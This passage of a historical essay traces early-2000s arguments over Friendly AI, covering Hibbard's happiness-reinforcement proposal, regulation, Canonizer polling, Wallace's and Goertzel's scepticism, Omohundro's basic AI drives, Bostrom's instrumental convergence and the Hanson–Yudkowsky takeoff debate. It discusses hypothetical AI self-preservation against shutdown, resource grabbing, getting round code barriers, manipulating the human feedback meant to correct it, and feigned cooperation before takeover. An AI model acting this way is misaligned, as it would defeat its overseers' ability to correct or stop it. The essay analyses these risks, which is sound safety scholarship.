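Kurzweil's technical doubt applies more to confining a machine than to Yudkowsky's proposal, which was to build one that would not want to escape. Kurzweil's hope depends on people merging with machines before, or at least as, machines that can do without people arrive. If a laboratory builds a separate superintelligence first, society's tolerance will matter only to the extent that someone has built it into the machine. People who merged with machines would also bring their other values, including those that have led to most of history's wars.

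### Hibbard against the Singularity Institute

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, agreed with Yudkowsky that unsafe AI was a great danger and that designers had to give machines the right values. They disagreed about how designers should do this and who was most likely to get it wrong.

Hibbard set out his method in a 2001 column, *Super-Intelligent Machines*. He wanted engineers to begin with fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Human happiness would give these machines positive reinforcement, the signal that makes a learning system repeat what it has just done, and unhappiness would give them negative reinforcement. Hibbard described this as designing machines to love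 humans.

In May 2003, Hibbard attacked the rival approach, set out in the design recommendations of the Singularity Institute (SIAI), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003). He complained that the recommendations contained no rigorous standard for words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", and left the programmers, or the AI itself, to decide what those words meant. He also objected to the final definition of Friendliness, because the AI could apply it only after learning enough about most of humanity to analyse people's minds into layers. By then it would already be superintelligent, and he wanted to know what values would guide it in the meantime. He also thought that the Institute's model of intelligence, based on Bayesian reasoning (updating probabilities in the light of evidence), left out the learning from experience on which reasoning depends.

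Durant Schoon, a member of the mailing lists where Hibbard had posted the critique, defended the Institute. Schoon (2003) argued that a machine is safer if it understands the reasons for its values, because it can then reconstruct them if they are corrupted, which it could not do with values a programmer had simply fixed in place. He also warned that a machine that pursued human happiness literally could leave everyone invaded by tiny robots dispensing bliss. Andrew Lias had raised the same worry in less detail in 2000.

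Hibbard made his best argument in his reply of 16 May, that "values can only be derived from other values." An AI that learns why its values are good has to judge them, and it needs some values to do that. Its reasoning therefore has to start from some values, and the Institute had been vague about which ones.

I think this is logically right but a little unfair to Yudkowsky. He did supply an interim rule, about involuntary pain and death and doing what people ask, and a list of initial decisions for the programmers to build in. But he also hoped that a machine might find moral truths that did not depend on any it had already accepted, which Hibbard said could not happen. Without such truths, the values a machine starts with matter a great deal, and the word "involuntary" in Yudkowsky's rule is not much more precise than "good".

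Hibbard's reply about the bliss robots was weaker. He argued that drugs make people happy only in the short term, and that an intelligent machine would learn this. That is true of current drugs, but a superintelligence might invent one that worked for a lifetime, or make Lias's permanent changes to the brain. A machine that values long-term happiness would then have a strong reason to do either. Hibbard's more general safeguard was to keep humans "in the loop", so that people would go on rewarding and punishing the machine by being happy or unhappy, and its values would change along with theirs. But a machine that can alter how people feel can also alter the signal meant to correct it. Yudkowsky's imaginary programmer faced the same problem when his AI offered to make him satisfied.

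### Regulation

The angriest part of the dispute was about politics. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had argued against government regulation because he didn't believe anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write well-organised code, which would produce code that only looked well organised. He expected legislators to prefer rules that sounded unbreakable but were useless, such as Asimov's laws. He thought a review board would help only if one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. He preferred to rely on the most advanced projects, which would probably have the brightest researchers and so the people best able to handle the problem.

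Hibbard thought this was naive about power. Researchers would have the ideas, but the most dangerous machines would run on $5 billion computers owned by corporations and governments, not on the researchers' $5,000 desktops. Corporations would choose the machines' values to serve profit, and governments would choose them to serve political and military power. Governments might also seize the research, as he said they had done with work on cryptography in the 1970s. He called for a public movement strong enough to force regulation, and for an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, much as governments already restrain companies that make dangerous cars or pollute rivers. At the Institute's request, he also drafted a regulation that he considered enforceable.

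Yudkowsky mostly feared that well-meaning people would make a technical mistake, while Hibbard feared competent people with bad intentions. Bright researchers offer some protection against mistakes, but none against an employer who wants the wrong thing. Yudkowsky had half admitted this when he remarked that researchers in a commercial project might not be free to decide how much time to spend on Friendliness. Hibbard's agency could forbid a company to build a machine that served only its shareholders, but it could not ensure that a machine meant to serve everybody did so.

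Yudkowsky's later change of mind also weakens his case against regulation. In 2001 he was content to trust the selection of the best projects, but by his own account he decided in late 2002 that even the best project in the world could get everyone killed. That leaves much less reason to trust the leading researchers with the matter, though it doesn't show that legislators would handle it better.

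Ben Goertzel, who took part in the discussion, suggested that a key disagreement was how quickly the Singularity would develop. A hard takeoff would leave no time for a public movement or an inspection, and Schoon wrote that no regulatory guidelines would help in that case. This is true of regulation that begins after the takeoff has started, but an agency that inspected projects beforehand, as Hibbard wanted, could still have done its job however fast the takeoff was.

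### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky returned to Hibbard's happiness proposal in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he circulated in 2006 and published in 2008. He objected that a superintelligence built to value smiles would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that this assumed an absurdly bad version of his idea. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognised human expressions more accurately than any person, and it would not mistake a molecular drawing for a happy human.

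The objection is more serious than it sounds. Engineers train a recogniser on examples, and many different rules fit the same examples. If every smiling face in the training set belongs to a living person, engineers can't tell from those examples whether the machine has learned to recognise a happy person or a certain arrangement of curves. The difference matters only once a very capable system starts looking for the easiest way to get a positive signal. In the 2001 version of the plan, simple machines would learn to recognise happiness, and engineers would then fix the result into more intelligent ones. A superintelligence built this way might know that the pictures were not people and still produce them, because it valued the pictures. Hibbard's reply therefore works only if the recogniser is excellent before the superintelligence starts using it.

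If the machine were excellent at recognizing happiness, that would fix the fault Yudkowsky ridiculed, and the machine would make real people happy. But nothing in the proposal would stop it from doing so by changing their brains, which is the fault Lias described in 2000.

In 2012 Hibbard published a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledging a mistake in the proposal he had made in that column. His argument about politics does not depend on the recogniser, because a corporation that had solved every technical problem in this dispute could still choose whose happiness its machine should promote.

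## Counting the camps in 2007

By 2007, people had been arguing about Friendly AI on mailing lists for years, and a newcomer who wanted to know who held which position had to read the archives. Brent Allsop, a regular on those lists, hoped his website, Canonizer, would make that unnecessary. Its users write out the competing positions on a disputed question and sign the one they agree with, and the site counts the signatures.

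### How Canonizer counts

Each question on the site is a topic, and each written position on it is a camp. Anyone who dislikes all the camps can write another. People who don't want to follow a topic closely can delegate their support to someone they trust, and their support moves whenever that person changes camps. Readers can also choose the rule for adding up supporters, which might count everyone equally or give extra weight to people who know the subject.

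The choice of rule can decide which camp is ahead. Suppose ten people have signed up to two camps, and readers can either count everyone once or count AI researchers three times (the figures are invented):

| Camp | Researchers | Others | Everyone counts once | Researchers count three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI must be designed to be friendly | 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| The concern is mistaken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

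The first camp leads the sceptics 6 to 4 when everyone counts equally, but trails 8 to 10 when researchers are given extra weight. Counting researchers double would produce a tie at 7, so any weight above two puts the sceptics ahead. Equal counting ignores expertise, but weighting requires deciding who the experts on Friendly AI are, and people disagree about that too.

Delegation can also change the totals a lot. If two of the five non-researchers in the first camp have delegated their support to another of the five, and she changes her mind, the equal count goes from 6–4 in favour of friendly design to 7–3 against it, even though only she has reconsidered the question.

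Allsop (2018) explained in *Canonizer 2.0* that people who disagree should put what they share into a larger camp and split only over the rest. This suits a question like Friendly AI, because people who reject the idea for incompatible reasons can sign different statements. But the grouping still affects which side seems to be winning. Suppose six people think friendly design is necessary, five expect machines to remain tools, and four expect them to be benevolent. The first camp is the largest, but if the other two share a parent camp called "the concern is mistaken", the sceptics lead by 9 to 6.

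Allsop wanted the number of camps to shrink. He said that splitting a camp reduces its influence, so its members have a strong reason to negotiate wording they can all sign. He complained that traditional surveys concentrate on what people disagree about. He thought the PhilPapers survey of philosophers' views was a disaster because it reinforced a false belief that philosophers had reached no consensus. The incentive he described may well help people find real agreement. It may also lead them to sign something vague, and the site would then count vague wording encouraged by its own rules as consensus. For example, nearly everybody in this dispute could sign "AI should be good for people", including those who expect it to be good without any help.

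A social psychologist on the mailing list asked Allsop who the respondents were, and warned that the wording of questions can sway opinions wildly. Allsop replied that traditional surveys need that kind of vetting, but that on Canonizer, as on Wikipedia, the crowd does it. This addresses the worry about wording better than the worry about respondents, because members who find a statement biased can start a rival camp, but rewriting statements won't bring in people who have never heard of the site.

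*Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) proposes questionnaires that evolve as respondents contribute to them, so that researchers can collect quantitative data and still learn things they had not thought to ask about. Michie's 1972 poll, which offered three fixed answers on takeover, could have benefited from this method.

Allsop proposed to measure the quality of an argument by how many people it converts. He also hoped that experiments would eventually eliminate every camp but one, and reported that data from the Large Hadron Collider had already falsified one camp's position on another topic. Conversions measure how persuasive an argument is, but bad arguments can be persuasive. Experiments are a bigger problem, because the direct way to test whether AI needs friendly design is to build a superintelligence without it. If AI does need it, the test could kill everyone. Testing weaker machines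 would be safer, but Yudkowsky's cheesecake machine, which cooperates for as long as it needs people, would pass.

### Allsop's own view

In May 2007 the subject came up again on extropy-chat, the successor to the Extropians list, in a thread titled "Unfrendly [sic] AI is a mistaken idea". Allsop asked people in different camps to rework their old posts into concise statements of their views and add them to the list or the Canonizer topic.

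Allsop had given some of his own views in the 2000 thread with Lias and Molloy. Other members had compared people facing a superintelligence to ants facing people. In *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Allsop (2000) called ants a poor comparison because they probably feel little or nothing. He wrote that there is nothing wrong with throwing away a computer, since it can't feel either. He asked readers to imagine instead that they had been created by a pack of dogs, which obviously have feelings.

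Most people would feel that they owed such dogs some kindness. That is a reason for a machine to treat its makers well, but a machine will act on it only if it cares about feelings. A paperclip maximiser could know that people suffer and still carry on making paperclips. Even people, who care about feelings, eat pigs despite knowing that pigs have feelings.

Allsop also asked why progress should accelerate for "just one seed program all alone" when the rest of civilisation would be accelerating too. Michael Lorrey replied that the machine would improve at its own exponential rate, while most people would still advance at a biological rate or, at best, an augmented one. Allsop answered sarcastically that no god would come down and forbid people to augment themselves as well.

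Both may be right about the direction of change, but the outcome depends on the rates. If people doubled their abilities every year and the machine doubled its own every month, after one year people would be twice as capable and the machine 4,096 times as capable. Allsop's argument requires people to keep up, but a program can be improved without operating on a brain. His argument is stronger if "civilisation" includes other machines. It would be harder for a single program to pull ahead of thousands of programs of similar ability, although those programs would protect people only if their goals included doing so.

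In a third post, Allsop answered the objection that a mind which always does what is best would be a slave to "the best". He argued that a mind that knows what is best, and can always choose and get it, is not enslaved, because nobody can choose what they do not want. This is a good defence of Friendly AI against people who think it cruel to design a machine's desires, but it doesn't show that designing them is unnecessary. If a machine can only choose what it wants, a great deal depends on what its makers cause it to want.

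### Wallace's fighter jet

Russell Wallace (2007), in *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea*, answered Allsop's request on 24 May. He thought the distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI came from imagining machines as people, because humans have never met a general intelligence other than their own and so picture an AGI as a metal man. Even experts who try to avoid this still talk about "human-level AGI", a phrase that suggests a self-willed mind whose motives people have to trust.

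Wallace denied that there was any such level to reach. He asked whether an F-22, an American fighter jet, has bird-level flight. It flies far faster than any bird, but people have to manufacture, refuel and maintain it, while birds do all of that for themselves. No known law of physics forbids a jet that could do the same, but Wallace thought professional engineers would never build one, because the extra abilities would add cost and serve no practical purpose. Hobbyists would have to build it. He argued that intelligence also has a "complex shape" and no single scale. Computers were already a quadrillion times better than people at arithmetic and hopeless at almost everything else. He therefore saw no more need to give an AGI every human ability than to give a jet every ability of a bird.

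Wallace wrote his other argument as computer code. He said that no function can take a program alone and return its intelligence. The function must also take a job, and even then nobody can compute it in general. An AGI left to itself would therefore have no reason to prefer one design for a successor over another, or to build a successor at all. Jobs come from the real world, which people run, and Wallace thought this alone would keep people involved. He expected AGI to be an extension of the human mind, like existing software, and to develop by becoming more useful to people at each step. He considered the question of whether it would be friendly irrelevant.

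The jet comparison doesn't show that people would be safe, because a machine needs to beat people in only a few respects to be dangerous to them. An F-22 cannot lay eggs, but it could shoot down any bird. But it would not be much of a threat to birds if it relied on them to refuel it. Similarly, a machine that needs people for electricity and spare parts has a reason to keep them alive, and they have a way to stop it. That protection lasts only as long as the machine depends on people, and Wallace was too quick to say that engineers have no practical reason to end that dependence. Companies automate work like refuelling and maintenance whenever it is cheaper to do so, and they could make machines self-sufficient one step at a time without trying to copy a human being.

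One program can also be better than another even if there is no single scale of intelligence. Suppose one program scores 9 at chemistry and 2 at persuasion, while another scores 4 and 6. Which one is cleverer depends on how much each skill counts, just as the leading camp on Canonizer depends on the weighting rule. But a program that scores 10 and 7 beats both under any weighting. Similarly, if machines outdid people at every job that matters for running the world, they would be more capable at running it, and nobody would need a total score to show this.

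Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, ran into the same difficulty when they surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. They were unsure whether anyone could compare intelligence along a single dimension, so they asked about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. Wallace would have little reason to object to that definition, since it is based on jobs.

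His argument about successors fails even if we accept its premises. Once a machine has a job, even one a person gave it, Wallace's function ranks possible successors by how well each would do that job, so the machine has a reason to build the best one it can find. The machine that turned the solar system into computing hardware was also doing what somebody had asked, and the fear was about its methods.

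Wallace might have replied that people would notice in time if a machine was about to do its job in a disastrous way. He thought people would have to understand an AGI to keep improving it, so engineers would have to confine "black box" methods, whose workings nobody can follow, to isolated modules. That would have given people a good chance of catching such a machine. But the large language models of the 2020s are huge neural networks that even their makers understand only in part, and companies have improved them largely by training them on more data with more computing power.

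He was right that people tend to keep machines they find useful and drop the others. This puts some pressure on developers to make machines that do what their buyers want. As Hibbard had argued, though, what a corporation or an army wants may be bad for everybody else. Choosing the most useful machine at each step would also fail to weed out one that behaves well only while people can still replace it.

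Wallace therefore belongs partly with those who say "never", because he thought human-like AGI would never be a practical product, and partly with those who expect ordinary engineering to make machines safe. His way of looking at AI is still common. The 111 AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) clustered into one group that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, also begins *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025) by pointing out that people's intuitions about intelligence come from minds that evolved.

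### Does a clever machine need feelings?

By June the thread had turned to whether anything can be intelligent without emotions. If it can't, Wallace was wrong to treat AGI as just another tool, and an intelligent machine might feel compassion or resentment. Lee Corbin said he had once agreed with another member, John Clark, because an experiment with cards seemed to show that people need some emotion to think as well as they can.

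Papaioannou (2007), in the same thread, quoted at length from the experiment, which Antoine Bechara and colleagues had published in *Science* in 1997. Players got $2,000 in imitation money and four decks of cards. Each card paid $100 in decks A and B and $50 in decks C and D, but some cards also carried a penalty, and the penalties in A and B were large enough to make those decks lose money overall. The experimenters didn't tell the players this, or that the game would stop after 100 cards. They tested ten normal people and six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They recorded the players' choices and measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating. From the twentieth card on, they also periodically asked the players what they thought was going on.

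By about the tenth card, the normal players had begun to sweat before they picked from a bad deck. At card 20 they still said they had no idea how the game worked. By about card 50 they all had a hunch that decks A and B were riskier, and by card 80 seven of the ten could explain why. The other three never could, but they chose well anyway. None of the patients sweated in anticipation, and the three who worked out which decks were bad still chose badly.

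The last result stands out because those three patients understood the game and still didn't act on what they knew. But three people is a very small sample, and Papaioannou mentioned a later replication in which players who chose well reportedly did consciously know which decks were good. The patients had also lost part of a brain that had evolved to work with that part in place, so their failure doesn't show that every kind of mind needs such a part.

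Papaioannou made a similar point. He accepted that people need emotion to be motivated and to prefer one thing to another, but he did not think we could learn much about AI from this. He wrote that nobody writing a program to win the card game would begin by inventing an electronic version of emotional learning, except perhaps as an academic exercise.

A program could play the game with simple arithmetic. Suppose ten cards from a bad deck pay $1,000 and cost $1,250 in penalties, while ten from a good deck pay $500 and cost $250. A program that keeps an average for each deck would get −$25 a card for the first and +$25 for the second, and would choose the second. If that average counts as an emotion because it steers the program away from bad decks, as the sweating seemed to steer people, then every machine that prefers one outcome to another has emotions. That would include a paperclip maximiser,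 and having emotions would not make it any kinder.

Clark believed that emotion had evolved before intelligence, and Papaioannou agreed. Jeffrey Herrlich (2007), also in the thread, argued instead that intelligence had to come first, then consciousness, then emotion. He said that an insect has some intelligence, and that a person's visual cortex has to process what the eyes take in before the person can consciously see a loved one and feel anything about them.

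Herrlich used "intelligence" for any information processing useful to an animal, while Clark presumably meant something closer to reasoning, so they could both be right. An unemotional AI is compatible with intelligence and emotion having evolved in either order. If Herrlich is right, evolution has already produced some intelligence without feeling. If Clark is right, human reasoning developed on top of older emotions, but engineers do not have to follow that order.

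Corbin had defended the idea of an unemotional AI years earlier. In May 2001 Damien Sullivan had joked about an AI that cursed its makers for giving it a mind as badly organised as their own. In *Keeping AI at bay*, Corbin (2001) called this a very common error and repeated Yudkowsky's view that such emotions appear in an AI only if somebody designs them in or they evolve. But Sullivan had specified that his AI had evolved, so it fell under Corbin's own exception. Whether an AI has such emotions therefore depends on how people make it, as with Yudkowsky's punched AI.

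The dispute settles less about Friendly AI than its participants may have hoped. Advocates of Friendly AI feared a machine that pursues the wrong goal very well, and a machine can do that without feeling anger or pity. If it had feelings, people would still need to know what those feelings were about.

### Who signs, and who does not

No dated tally from the early days of the Canonizer topic has been found, nor has the wording of its camps at the time, so it is unclear which camp led in 2007. An undated figure would be of little use because the totals change whenever someone signs on to a camp, leaves one or delegates their support.

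Even a complete record would mostly describe one small community. Allsop had invited people on extropy-chat, where many of the participants had known each other for years. Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, recalled that he, Ben Goertzel and Yudkowsky were all on the same mailing list in the late 1990s. They did not all agree, and Clark was writing to endorse nearly everything in Goertzel's rebuttal of Yudkowsky's latest book. But people who join a list about the far future of technology have usually decided that superintelligence is worth discussing, so very few of them would probably sign on to a camp that calls it impossible, however many AI researchers elsewhere thought so.

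The signers also added themselves to the count, so a small effort could change the result. If a topic had twelve supporters, split 7 to 5, someone in the smaller camp could put it ahead by persuading three friends to join. Members of the larger camp who changed their minds might never return to the site to withdraw their support. Friends and rivals could also see who had signed, which may have discouraged people who were unsure.

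A Canonizer topic like this is much better as a record of reasons. Michie's results don't show why about half of the respondents called the risk of takeover negligible. On Canonizer, Wallace could have signed a statement about jobs and Allsop one about feelings, and a reader could have checked whether the arguments against one statement also worked against the other. If a supporter then changed camps, the reader would also know which arguments that person had accepted before and after.

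### Klein's poll

In August 2007 Bruce Klein ran an informal survey on when AI might surpass the human level. Klein worked with both the Singularity Institute and Novamente, Goertzel's AGI company. Müller and Bostrom mention his survey in a footnote to their list of earlier polls. They say it produced a few numerical results and some interesting comments, but they do not give the numbers or say whom he asked.

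Klein's question had an advantage over Allsop's, because time can prove a date wrong. A prediction of 2015 has already failed, but there may never be a clear test of whether AI has to be designed to be friendly. However, a date is very weak evidence of what someone thinks about friendliness. Two people could both name 2030, one looking forward to a benevolent superintelligence and the other expecting to be killed by it. The answers are mainly relevant to whether it was too early to start work, and even someone who expected superintelligence in 2100 might think that the work would take a century.

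Many people around the Singularity Institute expected it much sooner. About 600 people attended the Institute's second Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reported that they considered whether a super-smart AI would keep humans as pets or turn the Earth, including its people, into computing material. They were thinking of 2030, or 2050 at the latest.

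A more academic audience had been much less confident the year before. AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, marked fifty years since McCarthy's workshop. All the living participants in that workshop attended, along with other prominent AI researchers, a group of graduate students and a few theorists. The organisers asked them multiple-choice questions, which they answered on wireless voting devices, and Müller and Bostrom later published some of the results:

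| Question | Answers | Within 50 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will machines be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence? | 123 | 23 (19%) | 50 (41%) | 50 (41%) |
| When will people understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought? | 89 | 44 (49%) | 26 (29%) | 19 (21%) |

(The 44 include five people who thought that the understanding already existed.)

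In the first row, four in ten of the AI conference attendees who answered thought that machines would never simulate all of human intelligence, and a similar share thought it would take more than fifty years. If researchers like these had been asked about Friendly AI, many might have dismissed the question before considering goals or design, and the result would then have been very different from a count on extropy-chat.

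The second row shows why polls should be compared with caution. On the same day, people at the same conference gave much more optimistic answers to a similar-sounding question. Thirty-four fewer people answered it. If all of them had said "never" to the first question, their absence would explain the drop in "never" answers, but not why 21 more people chose a date within fifty years. Some may have expected understanding to come well before a working machine, and others may have balked at the words "every other aspect". Klein's "greater-than-human level AI" is at least as open to interpretation, since one respondent could take it to mean a machine that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks and another a machine that outperforms them at everything.

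## The arguments between specialists, 2007 to 2012

Three months after Klein's poll, Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist in Palo Alto, argued online that a machine with harmless goals could still do harm. Wallace had expected engineers to keep AI safe by making it more useful at each step, but Omohundro thought that a machine doing a useful job well would have reasons to protect itself and to take other people's property, unless somebody designed it not to.

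### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) used the word "drives" for tendencies that appear in a sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He presented the idea in a ten-minute talk at an AGI workshop in Memphis in March 2008. An earlier speaker, on the ethics of military robots, had suggested that some of the audience might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro responded with a warning, recorded in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), that a carelessly designed chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

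He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether engineers built it from neural networks or logical rules. A chess robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so by its own standards it should try hard to prevent that, even if it has no fear of death. More computers, energy and time would help it play, so it should try to get them even if it has no desire for power. If its goal covers only chess, it has no reason to care whom it takes them from.

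The robot would also gain from improving itself. A better learning algorithm would help it in every later game, but an accidental change to its goals would do damage for just as long. So it has a reason to study its own workings and write out its goals clearly before it changes anything. Omohundro doubted that designers could simply forbid self-improvement. If they put the robot's code behind a barrier, it would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build another agent to do the new computations, or run a new layer of software on top of the old one and change that.

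He also expected such machines to become more consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. If each move costs $100, they will lose $300 on every loop and gain nothing. According to the expected utility theorem in economics, an agent is safe from such losses only if it acts as though it gave every outcome a value, weighted the values by their probabilities and chose the action with the highest total. Competition and natural selection eliminate only the mistakes that somebody is already exploiting, but a self-improving machine can look for its own weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

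Bostrom later pointed out that an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent and saves itself some effort. That weakens the case for perfect rationality but not the rest of the argument, because even a fairly inconsistent machine can work out that it can't play chess while it is switched off.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that a machine will protect its goals. A machine might have a strange goal about its own stored goals, or it might delete part of them to save memory. The third and more interesting exception came from Carl Shulman, who worked with the Singularity Institute. A machine might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and let others see this desire so that they would be afraid to attack. In 2001 Yudkowsky had called an instinct to retaliate a mistake, because a machine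 can decide whether to hit back after it is attacked. But an opponent who expects the machine to wait and decide may attack because the machine may not find revenge worthwhile.

The argument depends on how far ahead the machine's goal reaches. A robot whose goal covers all the chess it will ever play has a strong reason to survive, while a program that only has to find the best move in the next minute has hardly any. Omohundro's conclusion was milder than his comparison to a sociopath suggests. He wanted engineers to design such systems very carefully, and he ended the talk hopeful that they could.

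In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that he had expected his audiences to agree that this was an issue and start working out safe designs, but some people stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him. He added that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic. The title of Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) suggests that the hostility lasted.

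### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Yudkowsky (2008) made the case to a different audience in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in a book about disasters that could threaten humanity as a whole. He focused less on what a machine would want than on why people misjudge it. He argued that many people think they understand intelligence, though few think they understand the inside of a star. Yudkowsky (2006) had opened the draft by writing that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it".

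One of his examples was old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why a giant insect would find her attractive, and treated attractiveness as a property of the woman when it depends on the mind looking at her. People who expect any intelligent machine to see the point of kindness may be making the same mistake.

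Yudkowsky also distinguished philosophical failure, in which people succeed in building the wrong thing, from technical failure, in which the machine does not work as its makers think it does. Yudkowsky used Hibbard's smile detector as an example of technical failure. The distinction matters because good intentions give little protection against technical failure.

In 2012 Bostrom combined two parts of the argument, orthogonality for the machine's ends and instrumental convergence for its means. He named five things that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal: survival, keeping that goal unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He thought that for software, keeping the goal was more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself can lose any one copy as long as another keeps pursuing the same goal.

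Bostrom argued that a modest goal would not solve the problem, using the example of a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine will continue as long as checking has no downside and no other action is worth more. A designer could give it a reason to stop, such as a penalty for every resource it uses, but doing so is already safety work.

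Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He was also more cautious than Omohundro about how widely the argument applies. An agent that can easily get expert advice may not need to be cleverer. Without advanced technology, gathering more resources may use up more than it brings in, and an agent with powerful rivals may find that the rivals have already taken everything.

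Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) noted that Bostrom's argument implicitly relies on a further thesis, that some of the "good tricks" very different machines would all adopt are bad for people. Taking all the available matter and energy clearly is bad for people, but learning more physics need not be.

### Would one machine outrun the world?

The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about this in late 2008 on the blog they shared. The collected exchange (Hanson and Yudkowsky) runs to more than 700 pages, including later additions. Hanson's essay "What Core Argument?" appears almost 400 pages into the collection.

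Hanson asked why a single project should go from insignificance to control of the world before anybody else caught up. Farming and then industry each made the economy grow far faster, but no one village or factory ended up owning everything. Inventors copied, bought and stole each other's ideas, and each invention depended on many others. Hanson expected AI to advance the same way, through many small improvements by many groups.

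Yudkowsky replied that the inventors' brains stayed much the same in all those cases, so past growth may be a poor guide to a machine that improves itself, like the one Good described. He also pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain gave one species control over the rest.

Whether one project could take over the world depends a good deal on how long its lead lasts compared with the time AI takes to double in ability. Suppose that a project is eight weeks ahead of its rivals (the figures are invented). If abilities double every year, the project is about 11% more capable than its rivals, which is too small an advantage to take over the world. If abilities double every week, it is 256 times as capable. Hanson's argument is strongest if ideas leak quickly or the doubling is slow. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had any direct evidence about AI that improves itself.

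Hanson disputed the claim that people could not correct a mistake. In a world of many similar systems, one with bad goals would meet resistance, and its faults would probably show. But this protects people only if enough of the other systems are on their side. Systems with different bad goals might keep each other in check and still leave nothing for people.

Some who shared his doubts were also sceptical that Friendly AI would help if he was wrong. One commenter on LessWrong, a site that Yudkowsky had founded, thought it very unlikely that an unnoticed machine in a basement would take over the world within a month. In *Ben Goertzel* (2010), the same commenter thought it even less likely that a small, secretive team would be the one to make such a machine safe. Someone with that view could expect friendly design to be no help if AI took over that quickly, and not to be needed if it developed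 more slowly.

### Goertzel's Scary Idea

The post under discussion there was by Goertzel, a former insider at the Singularity Institute. In 2008 the Institute and his company had jointly funded the start of OpenCog, his project to build an open-source AGI, and for a time he had the title of the Institute's Director of Research. By 2010 the Institute's supporters were filling his blog with comments saying they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it didn't kill everybody. One told him that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

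Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case and that its ethics were a very important problem. He rejected the claim that building advanced AGI without a proof of its friendliness was highly likely to end the human race. He could not find a clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together from four premises:

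1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for the real ones.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will probably produce a machine that ignores people's right to exist.

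He found the statement about random minds plausible but irrelevant, because nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give a machine a roughly human-like design and friendly-looking goals, then bring it up with care and make it part of society. This is a fair objection, because the likely behavior of a random mind is little guide to the behavior of one designed and raised to be friendly. But the objection doesn't show that his approach would succeed in making a machine friendly.

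Goertzel also thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. LessWrong readers replied that he had misunderstood "fragile". They worried less about good values decaying than about programmers underestimating how complicated those values are and settling for a crude version. In the *Ben Goertzel* thread, they also noticed that he had practically agreed with them later in the same post, where he called human value fuzzy and ever-shifting and doubted that anyone could turn it into a precise goal.

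He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible but expected progress toward it to be gradual, with obvious signs of human-level intelligence first. He said he had no strong sense of the odds of different outcomes after a takeoff, which would depend on features of the machine that researchers had yet to identify. He was more worried about nasty people using early AGI for destruction.

Much of the post is about the word "provably". A proof applies to the real world only under assumptions about physics, and physicists revise those. The proof also needs an exact definition of friendliness. Goertzel suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals, but it needed far too much computation to build.

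One reason to want something close to proof anyway is that small risks of error add up over many generations of AI. One LessWrong commenter imagined an AI that designs a successor, inspects it to check that it has the same values and hands over control, after which the process repeats. Suppose that careful inspection lets a corrupted goal through once in a million times and hasty inspection once in a thousand (again, invented figures). After a thousand generations, the carefully inspected line of AIs still has a 99.9% chance of keeping its goals, while the hastily inspected line has about a 37% chance. If the program leaks and several groups run it, the hasty line will also get ahead.

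Goertzel proposed experimenting instead. Researchers would build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video-game characters, study their ethics along with their thinking, and only then decide whether to continue, pause or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity. He wrote that this would seem sensible to most AI researchers. He also argued that waiting would do harm, because AGI could cure diseases, and suggested that people who delayed it over speculative fears were killing his grandma.

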